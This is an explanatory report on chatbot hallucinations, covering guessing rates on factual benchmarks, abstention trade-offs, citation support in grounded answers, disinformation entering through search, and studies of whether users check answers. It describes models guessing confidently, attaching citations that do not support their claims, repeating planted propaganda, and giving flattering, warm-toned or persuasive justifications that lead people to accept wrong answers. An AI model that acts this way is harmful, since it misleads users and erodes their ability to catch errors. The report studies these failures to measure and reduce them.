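Much of the improvement in Mistral's biographies came from writing less. Even the version trained on randomly chosen claims did almost as well as the one trained on Wikipedia. The original model made roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per biography. After training with the probe, it made about eight supported and two or three unsupported claims, and it declined 29% of requests. The researchers kept the training texts to similar lengths to compare the filters fairly, so another developer might be able to keep more detail. The models are also old and small, and the benefit for current ones could be quite different.

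### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models must answer from memory, without searching the web. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another AI model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

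The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered partially. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer, not what share of its answers are false. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October 2026, dropping questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones.

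On this version, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both ran at maximum effort (the effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Google's models had much lower rates, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. The effort setting can make a big difference, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a rate of only 4% for Carbon at medium effort.

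These companies all compete on much the same tests, so the way tests are scored can't fully explain why some models guess so much more than others. Developers evidently have a good deal of control over this. On the test's earlier version, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest rise in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On the newer version, the rate later rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

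OpenAI has published much lower figures that it also calls hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) found that the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. OpenAI very probably measured something different from Artificial Analysis. A hallucination rate means little unless its publisher explains what it is a percentage of. If a model answers 96% of questions correctly, gets 2% wrong and declines the other 2%, it is wrong on 2% of all questions but on half of those it fails to answer correctly.

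Test scoring has begun to change in the direction that Kalai and colleagues want. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis now weights accuracy on these questions at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5%. If the hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that cut its rate from 50% to 4% would gain about 2.3 points overall. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were one point apart in October, so a gain of that size could give developers a reason to reduce hallucinations.

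### The price of declining

A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it often declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a threshold of 50%. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. The best of those models scored 4.8. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67 on the harder version.

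The table uses the published scores to estimate how many questions in every 100 each model got right, got wrong or did not fully answer. The last three columns show how each model would score with different penalties for errors.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
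| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 18 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4 | 38 | 54 | 46 | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is clearly the best of the four if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. With a penalty of three points, it is about level with the two Gemini models. At nine points, only the Gemini models score above zero, and Argon, which answers the fewest questions, comes first. This comparison is a little unfair to the Claude models, which might have declined more often if they had been told how heavily errors would be penalized. This is a practical reason to announce the threshold.

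Fable's hallucination rate works out at about 57%, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra, but only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong, because its broad knowledge leaves it fewer occasions to guess. It gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Opus 5.5, so better knowledge can reduce errors without leaving more questions unanswered.

Argon's caution may have led it to decline some questions that it would have got right. In September, on the earlier version of the test, it answered 50% of the questions correctly, five percentage points lower than Google's previous model of that class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly on the same version, but it made enough extra mistakes that their net scores were almost equal, at 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra.

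A refusal also makes work for the reader, but the work is more predictable. Leaving partial answers aside, someone who asked Argon 100 of these questions would have about 50 left to look up and two errors among the 50 answers. With Opus 5.5, there would be about 18 to look up and 17 errors among 82 answers. Argon's user has more research to do but knows which questions need it, while a user of Opus 5.5 would have to check all 82 answers to find the errors. Which model is preferable depends on the question. A voter who gets no answer about a registration deadline can ask the county, while one who gets a wrong answer may lose the chance to vote.

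These questions are deliberately difficult, and the models have to answer without searching, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. A model that always declined when it was unsure would still repeat the Wexcombe battle legend and the old registration deadline, because it could be more than 75% confident of both. A probe would probably not flag either claim.

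## Grounding answers in documents and citing them

A model with high confidence in last year's registration deadline is likely to state it rather than decline to answer, but it can give the right date if its input includes the county's current page. Grounded chatbots usually add citations that link their statements to source pages. When the search or the model goes wrong, a citation can make the error look well supported.

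### From question to cited answer

Suppose a Wexcombe voter asks a chatbot when the polls close on election day. A typical system goes through five steps, though the details differ between products.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Write a search | The model turns the question into search terms. | The terms leave out the state, and the results are about another Wexcombe. |
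| Rank the results | A search engine orders the pages, and software keeps the top few. | A page from the last election ranks above the current one. |
| Supply passages | Software cuts passages from the pages and gives them to the model with the question. | The passage with the hours loses its heading, "Early voting". |
| Write the answer | The model composes an answer from the passages. | It misreads a passage or adds something from memory. |
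| Attach citations | The model or other software links statements to pages. | A link leads to a page that does not contain the statement. |

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, built a system of this kind to stop models from writing false news articles on request. A model condensed each request into a short query, and a search service returned five documents, which worked better than three, ten or fifteen. Software discarded sources on a list of unreliable sites. A classifier then judged whether the documents supported the story, and the system wrote the article only if they did. This reduced the number of false articles produced by up to 53%. As with abstention, the trade-off was that the system also refused many true stories, because the documents did not clearly confirm them.

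A reader who opens every link in an AI research assistant's report won't learn which papers the assistant missed. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested these assistants, which run many searches and write a long report, on finding the papers that experts cite on a topic. The best assistant found 20.9% of them, and newer ones in a later test found at most 25.1%. Some of the omissions may be harmless, since experts don't all cite the same papers.

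### Measuring citation support

Researchers commonly use two measures of citation support. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

| Claim | Citations | Do they support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early voting starts on October 19. | County voting page (supports it); local newspaper (supports it) | Yes | Yes |
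| Polls close at 7 p.m. on election day. | County voting page (gives 8 p.m.) | No | No |
| Residents can vote by text message. | Satirical website (supports it); county home page (does not mention it) | Yes | No |
| The courthouse has a wheelchair ramp. | None | No | Yes |

Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%. Three of the five citations support their claim, so precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. Neither figure measures whether the claims are true. The claim about text messages is false even though it has a source, and the answer cites nothing for the ramp, which does exist.

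The scores also depend on the scoring rules. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research assistants, gives an uncited factual claim a recall score of zero, as in the calculation above. Leaving such claims out would raise recall to two out of three, or 67%. Its precision rule is lenient, because a citation passes if it supports some of the claim's key points. The county's voting page lists a 7 p.m. closing time, but for early voting, so a lenient judge might accept it for the second claim, which would raise precision to 80%.

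Differences like these may partly explain why studies of Google's AI Overviews disagree so widely. Xu and colleagues split overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text that the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 overviews on medical questions and found that 52.9% of statements with a citation the researchers could read lacked support. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation, and counting those as unsupported would lower the supported share from 47% to 33%.

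Xu and colleagues used trending searches, and medical statements may be harder to match to a page than statements about trending topics. The medical result also depends on HallOumi, the software used to check the statements, which may have marked some fair paraphrases as unsupported. An unsupported statement can still be true, so neither figure is an error rate.

Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Google's AI overviews were generally more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, although nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on that page. But a source's credibility had little to do with whether the overview represented it correctly, so Google's choice of sources does not seem to be the main problem.

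### Citations in long research reports

An AI research assistant may pass information through several agents before it reaches the reader. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors through three such assistants in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), choosing open-source ones that led a public ranking in May 2026. Some of the agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers sampled sentences from each agent and had an AI model judge whether the material the agent had received supported them and whether the agent had kept the citations.

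Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In AI-Q, an assistant from the chipmaker Nvidia, the share rose to 62.0% when an agent summarised all the results of a search together, and to 70.8% when another wrote notes from those summaries. Not all of these mistakes reached the reader, and the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support. In the rest, it relied on uncited material or left out citations. The percentages are rough, since the automated verdicts matched those of human reviewers on only 38 of 50 sentences.

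Based on this diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues made two simple changes. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and they gave it passages from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised citation recall by a modest five points without any new training or loss of quality in the reports.

Citation scores for commercial assistants vary widely between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On 100 other tasks, taken from actual use of the search assistant Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Such tests do not establish whether the cited web addresses exist, and readers cannot check a claim against a missing page.

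### The European broadcasters' study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest tests of AI answers about the news, run by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public media organisations in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcasters.

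They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Gemini accounted for many of the significant sourcing problems, which appeared in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, about 18% of answers would have had a significant sourcing problem, and about 34% would have had a significant problem of any kind.

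The wording of the questions may have hurt Gemini's results. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to any of its stories. The journalists were also judging how AI companies had used their employers' work, at a time when the EBU was calling for more control over such use. Still, many of the faults they found left little room for bias, such as the links to nonexistent pages that every assistant except Perplexity produced.

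Some of the worst answers contained accurate figures. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which suggests 11%. According to the cited source, researchers recorded 219 events but investigated only 29, and found an effect in 25 of those, or 86%. A reader who searched the source for "25" and "219" would have found both numbers and might have stopped checking.

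In another case, Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Finnish journalists used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make a statement look researched but do not support it.

The BBC's own share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the full study in 2026, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July. The four products have changed a lot since the test, so 45% is a poor guide to their current performance. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a more recent test of six chatbots on emerging news, which found large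 differences between regions and much worse answers when the question was flawed.

### How search imports falsehoods

A false story can dominate the search results if the people spreading it are the only ones who have written about it. In 2024, NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about "Greg Robertson", an invented Secret Service agent who was said to have discovered a wiretap at Donald Trump's home. Several repeated the story as fact and cited FlagStaffPost.com and HoustonPost.org, two sites in the Russian disinformation network that had started it. Reliable outlets had little reason to write about him until the story spread.

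Before chatbots could search, they often avoided such errors by declining to discuss recent news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero.

| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
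|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected it | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots therefore gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in a press release that the combined rate of repeating a claim or declining to answer fell from 49% to 35%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, though the ones they used to decline may have been harder. Whether this counts as progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than none. If each correct answer earned one point and each false answer lost one, the chatbots' net score per 100 questions would have slipped from 33 to 30.

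NewsGuard sells data for training and restricting AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need better information about sources. That is a reason to examine its methods closely, but not to dismiss its results. NewsGuard's later *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026. That audit used a new set of claims and added DeepSeek to the chatbots tested.

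A joint test with a news organisation produced a more encouraging result. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots rejected false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three quarters of the time. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six corrected the false premise. The two tests differed in almost every respect, so their results of 65% and 75%, eleven months apart, don't show that chatbots improved.

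| | NewsGuard, August 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 leading products | The 6 most used in the United States |
| False claims | 10 from that month's news | 15 spread by three governments or their allies |
| Questions | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral and leading |
| Age of the claims | Still spreading that month | Up to seven months |

The malicious prompts alone could account for the difference. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes them as attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. If a chatbot repeated a falsehood in response to 20% of neutral prompts, 25% of leading ones and 60% of malicious ones, the three rates would average 35%, but only 22.5% without the malicious prompts.

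The age of a claim matters because fact-checkers and reporters gradually add corrections to the search results. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* notes that models begin to cite these corrections as they appear, and Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, saw some chatbots correct their answers within days. NPR's chatbots had such corrections available for the older stories.

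NPR also counted an answer as successful only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. One Meta AI answer failed because it repeated an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. The remaining quarter of answers therefore includes muddled ones as well as ones that simply repeated the falsehood.

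NPR's comparison with ordinary search is more useful than a comparison with the earlier audit, because it used the same 30 questions at about the same time. NPR counted a search as a failure if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots left the false story unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's failed to reject the story in most cases. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the answers counted as failures included useful context. The objection is reasonable for everyday error rates, but people do ask about false stories while they are spreading.

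### Planted stories and empty search results

Researchers disagree about how much propagandists can influence chatbots by publishing material for them to find. NewsGuard blames networks that deliberately seed the web with false stories. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, has published an argument that what AI systems absorb and repeat is now a greater threat than what they create, and that propagandists can shape a chatbot's answers by publishing enough text.

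Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days, reportedly to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute in Washington, says that an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The amount of text and money shows how seriously the organisers took the idea, but not whether it changed any chatbot's answers.

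Others think propaganda mostly succeeds when a search finds little else. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NPR's own test fits this explanation fairly well. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as those sites appeared in ordinary search results, which suggests that chatbots don't select them disproportionately. Such sites did appear more often when Claude failed to reject a story than when it rejected one. The sites may have caused those failures, or the difficult questions may simply have had fewer good sources.

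Two experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers could turn off the chatbot's search. If it still repeated the story, that would suggest it learned the falsehood in training. They could also publish a reliable correction and leave the propaganda online. If the answer then improved, the problem was probably a lack of good sources. The corrections that Full Fact observed suggest the same, although nobody controlled for other changes to the chatbots. Falsehoods may enter through both training and search, since Graf and colleagues showed in a simulation that planted text can survive the filters used on training data.

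Some propaganda reaches users because they ask for it, not because a campaign fooled the chatbot. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports a test in which Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Three provided full summaries with links and quotes, in some cases after retrieving pages that mentioned the sanctions. A list of blocked sites could have prevented these answers, but it would not stop a chatbot from using a new site that nobody has identified yet.

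### Languages with less text on the web

Some languages have fewer reliable pages than others. Khan and colleagues tested their system on true and false claims in eight languages, and it often did best when the language matched the region the claim was about. It was less accurate on foreign subjects, such as claims about Cameroon in Turkish. In Igbo, a Nigerian language with relatively little text online, accuracy was low throughout. A system that requires confirmation will also reject more true stories in such languages, because there are fewer pages to confirm them.

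The EBU found that assistants were more likely to include links when they answered in English. Georgia's public broadcaster reported that most answers drew on English-language summaries even when the question asked for the broadcaster's own reporting. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67% across the participating organisations. The EBU warns against using these figures to rank languages, since each organisation rated only about 120 answers and some may have been stricter than others.

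Having plenty of text doesn't guarantee reliable answers either. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers linked the difference to state control of the media.

Search can sometimes make up for a shortage of sources in the reader's own language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found the only page debunking some conspiracy theories, which was in Turkish, and summarised it in English. Developers could build on this by having chatbots search in the language of the place concerned and answer in the reader's language.

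### What a citation saves the reader

A voter who doubts the 7 p.m. closing time would normally have to find the county's voting page, check that it is current and look up the hours. A good citation leaves only the last step, which may take less than a minute. Poor citations save much less work: Perplexity gave Norway's public broadcaster 19 links with one answer but referred to only three of them, and other links in the EBU study led to paywalls or to a site's front page.

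Citations also help a reader check whether a source supports an answer more than whether the answer is true. A link to the satirical story about voting by text message would only confirm the falsehood. Links also save time only for people who use them, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they do, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

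## Whether ordinary users check answers and catch the errors

Most people say they check chatbot answers at least some of the time. Records of their online activity suggest that many answers go unchecked, and people who do check still miss a good share of the errors. Someone who never opens a chatbot's links may still check its answers in other ways, such as running a separate search or asking a friend who knows the subject.

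### What people say they do

In May 2025, Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, a nonprofit that produces public-service advertising, surveyed 1,503 American adults (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). Respondents described in their own words whether, why and how they check results from generative AI. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always check. Another 18% simply said no.

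The 75% includes people who meant that they looked over the grammar or tone. Only 25% of answers described comparing the result with another source, though others may have done this without mentioning it. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, so 75% is probably too high.

Questions about regular checking produce lower figures. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites an international survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. It also cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. These results fit the Google survey if most people check occasionally and few do so habitually.

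People who don't check AI answers often have sensible reasons. Some respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they used AI only for entertainment or unimportant tasks. Others wanted to save time, and one wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

In the same survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts something they know. This may work for the claim that Wexcombe residents can vote by text message, which sounds odd, but not for the claim that polls close at 7 p.m., which is a normal closing time. Hallucinations tend to be plausible in the same way. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for something suspicious may not check an answer whose only errors are hard to spot.

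People can overestimate how reliably suspicion catches AI errors when they judge by the errors they remember. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two thirds of the AI users among them had noticed a hallucination, and 58% of that group recognised it by the poor quality of the answer. But participants could not report hallucinations they had missed. One said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

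### What people do online

The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent, in March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages with one. The count included only the first three links in each overview, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

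People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an overview and 16% of visits without. Google tends to show overviews for longer searches and for questions, which may attract fewer clicks anyway. The differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for this, but their study was observational, so it can't establish that the overviews caused them.

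A later experiment showed that AI overviews cause people to click on fewer ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension, which hid the overviews from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people for whom it was hidden. Agarwal (2026) revised the reduction to 39.8% in the abstract for a talk in July. Hiding the overviews did not change how satisfied people were with their searches.

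Many of the missing clicks would have been attempts to find an answer, not to verify one. Still, a voter who opens the county's page to find the polling hours reads them at the source. If an overview gives the hours, the voter has to decide to check them, and most people apparently don't.

Even people asked to judge an answer rarely open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. With 12 participants, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with Pew's finding from real searches.

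Clicks on citations do not capture all checking, so Pew's 1% can't be read as the share of people who check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or use any other site, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They visited many ordinary websites, but only 1% of these were links supplied by the chatbot.

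Checking depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People were more likely to check if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question was hard for a chatbot. They were not detectably more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, which is a problem with relying on users' suspicion to catch errors.

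Visiting more websites didn't predict better answers either. The questions were unusually hard to check, because the researchers had chosen ones with misleading search results and had given the chatbot the most common wrong answer. A search for the battle of Wexcombe would run into the same problem. Searching would presumably help more on easier questions.

Consulting a second AI tool was associated with higher accuracy overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right. When the first chatbot was wrong, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. A second chatbot may therefore help people more in confirming a true answer than in detecting a false one, particularly when both chatbots draw on the same misleading pages.

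### How many errors people catch when they look

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested people who had been told to check an AI's answers. They had a small open model from OpenAI extract five details from each of three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of the study and its main finding. All 15 answers were correct, so the researchers had the model write a plausible wrong version of each, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

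They recruited 162 members of the public through a website for paid research and showed them a mixture in which 30% of answers were wrong on average. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three aids, with 54 people in each group:

- the full article as a PDF, which they could search
- the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer
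- an explanation of the answer by an AI model

The paper reports each group's average time, accuracy and acceptance. Accuracy is the share of judgments that were right, and acceptance is the share of answers that participants marked as correct. The last three rows of the table are calculated from those averages.

| | Full document | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
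| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Errors among accepted answers (calculated) | 11% | 9% | 21% |

Accuracy hardly differs between the groups, and the differences could be due to chance. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 70%, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well people find errors. The detection rate, the share of wrong answers that a person marks as wrong, is more informative. If *d* is the detection rate and *a* is the share of right answers accepted, then:

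accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *a* and leaves accuracy − acceptance = 0.6*d* − 0.3. Therefore:

*d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the full document, this gives (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 74%. The same calculation gives about 81% for the passages and 40% for the AI explanation. Irons and colleagues also chart accuracy on the wrong answers alone, and their statistical tests are consistent with this order. The group with AI explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups, and it trailed the passages group by more than the full-document group.

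People with the AI explanation clearly overrelied on the AI, meaning they accepted its answers more often than its accuracy warranted. They accepted 86.5% of answers when only 70% were right, so they missed more than half of the errors. Yet they were about as confident in their own judgments as the other two groups. They also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although all three groups had the same one.

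The full-document group accepted 71.5% of answers, almost exactly the share that were correct, but still missed about a quarter of the errors. The acceptance rate looked right because people rejected about as many correct answers as they accepted wrong ones. A company that tracked only how often its staff accepted AI answers could wrongly conclude that they were checking well.

The explanations saved little or no time per error caught compared with the full document. At these speeds, people would take about 76 minutes to judge 100 answers with the full document and 42 minutes with an AI explanation. They would catch about 22 of the 30 errors with the document and 12 with the explanation, so both methods take about three and a half minutes per error caught. The passages take a little over two. These figures are rough because the researchers timed only correct judgments.

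The retrieved passages look like the best aid overall, but they are weaker for complicated answers. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple details such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full document did best. They did significantly better than people with AI explanations, though their lead over the passages group could have been chance. Still, the three retrieved paragraphs may leave out part of what a summary draws on, and the passages group was also the most likely to reject a right answer.

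The AI explanations might have worked better with different instructions. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although its explanations sometimes included objections anyway. Participants believed that a different AI would check the answer and report whether it was correct. The result therefore tells us more about the risk of persuasive explanations than about AI help in general. Software designed to look for errors has other problems, such as false alarms.

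Even the 74% catch rate is probably optimistic for everyday use. The participants had been told to check and had a reliable source in front of them, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't open it. A voter at home gets neither the instruction nor the source. If people checked one answer in four and caught 74% of the errors in those, they would catch about 18% of all errors. Specialists might do better than these participants, who were novices with no stake in the data.

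### Friendly chatbots, warnings and verification buttons

A chatbot's manner can affect whether people believe it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the participants used a chatbot that gave the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with it. But they were not measurably less accurate on those questions, and the effect was less certain when the researchers included right answers.

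Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, found a similar effect with health advice. They told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which gave everyone false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to a Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, September 2026).

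The experiment also tested ways to encourage checking. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second had to click a verification button before continuing, a third could choose whether to click one, and a fourth got no help. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

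People who chose to click may have been more doubtful from the start. The required button partly addresses this objection, since everyone in that group had to use it. A bigger limitation is that every answer was false, so the experiment could not measure whether verification also makes people doubt true answers. It also measured only how credible people found the answer, not whether they would have acted on it.

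A required confirmation button would reach people who never check by choice, but if one answer in 20 contains an error, 19 out of 20 clicks would confirm an answer that was already right. Many people would probably learn to click without reading.

Written warnings have done slightly better than the icon in the Penn State experiment. In January 2024, Nahar, Seo and colleagues had 419 people rate answers from an older version of ChatGPT from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate) (*Fakes of Varying Shades*, 2024). Some answers were true, some contained a subtle fabrication and some an obvious one. In one example, the sun looked pale violet from space in the subtle version and neon green in the obvious one. Half of the participants saw a warning beside each answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

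| Answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made people more doubtful of false answers without reducing their belief in true ones. But the effect was small, and it was smallest for the subtly false answers, which people most needed help with and which participants still rated above the middle of the accuracy scale. Participants were also rating the accuracy of one answer after another, whereas someone in a hurry may not notice the warning at all.

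Users prefer instructions to general warnings. Kelley and colleagues asked people to highlight the parts of sample messages that they liked or disliked. About 1.5 people liked "AI can make mistakes" for every one who disliked it, compared with four for every one for "Verify the results". People may still ignore a message they like, however. Some respondents wanted to know how to verify results quickly. They could do this with a link to the county's voting page with the relevant line highlighted, which is similar to how the passages in the CSIRO experiment worked.

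### When errors become rare

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It is best known from visual inspection, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. After hundreds of harmless bags, a screener expects the next one to be harmless too, gives up the search sooner and needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

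If the same thing happens with AI text, better prevention will make the remaining errors harder for people to catch. We can't tell from the experiments above whether it does, because each kept the share of false answers fixed. They also used far more errors than most people encounter. False answers made up 30% of the total in the CSIRO experiment, half in the one by Yazan and colleagues, two thirds in the one by Nahar and colleagues and 100% in the Penn State study. In the autumn 2026 election test, about 5% of answers contained a clear factual error. Applying the experiments' detection rates to everyday use therefore assumes that people catch rare errors as often as common ones, which would be surprising given the results from visual inspection.

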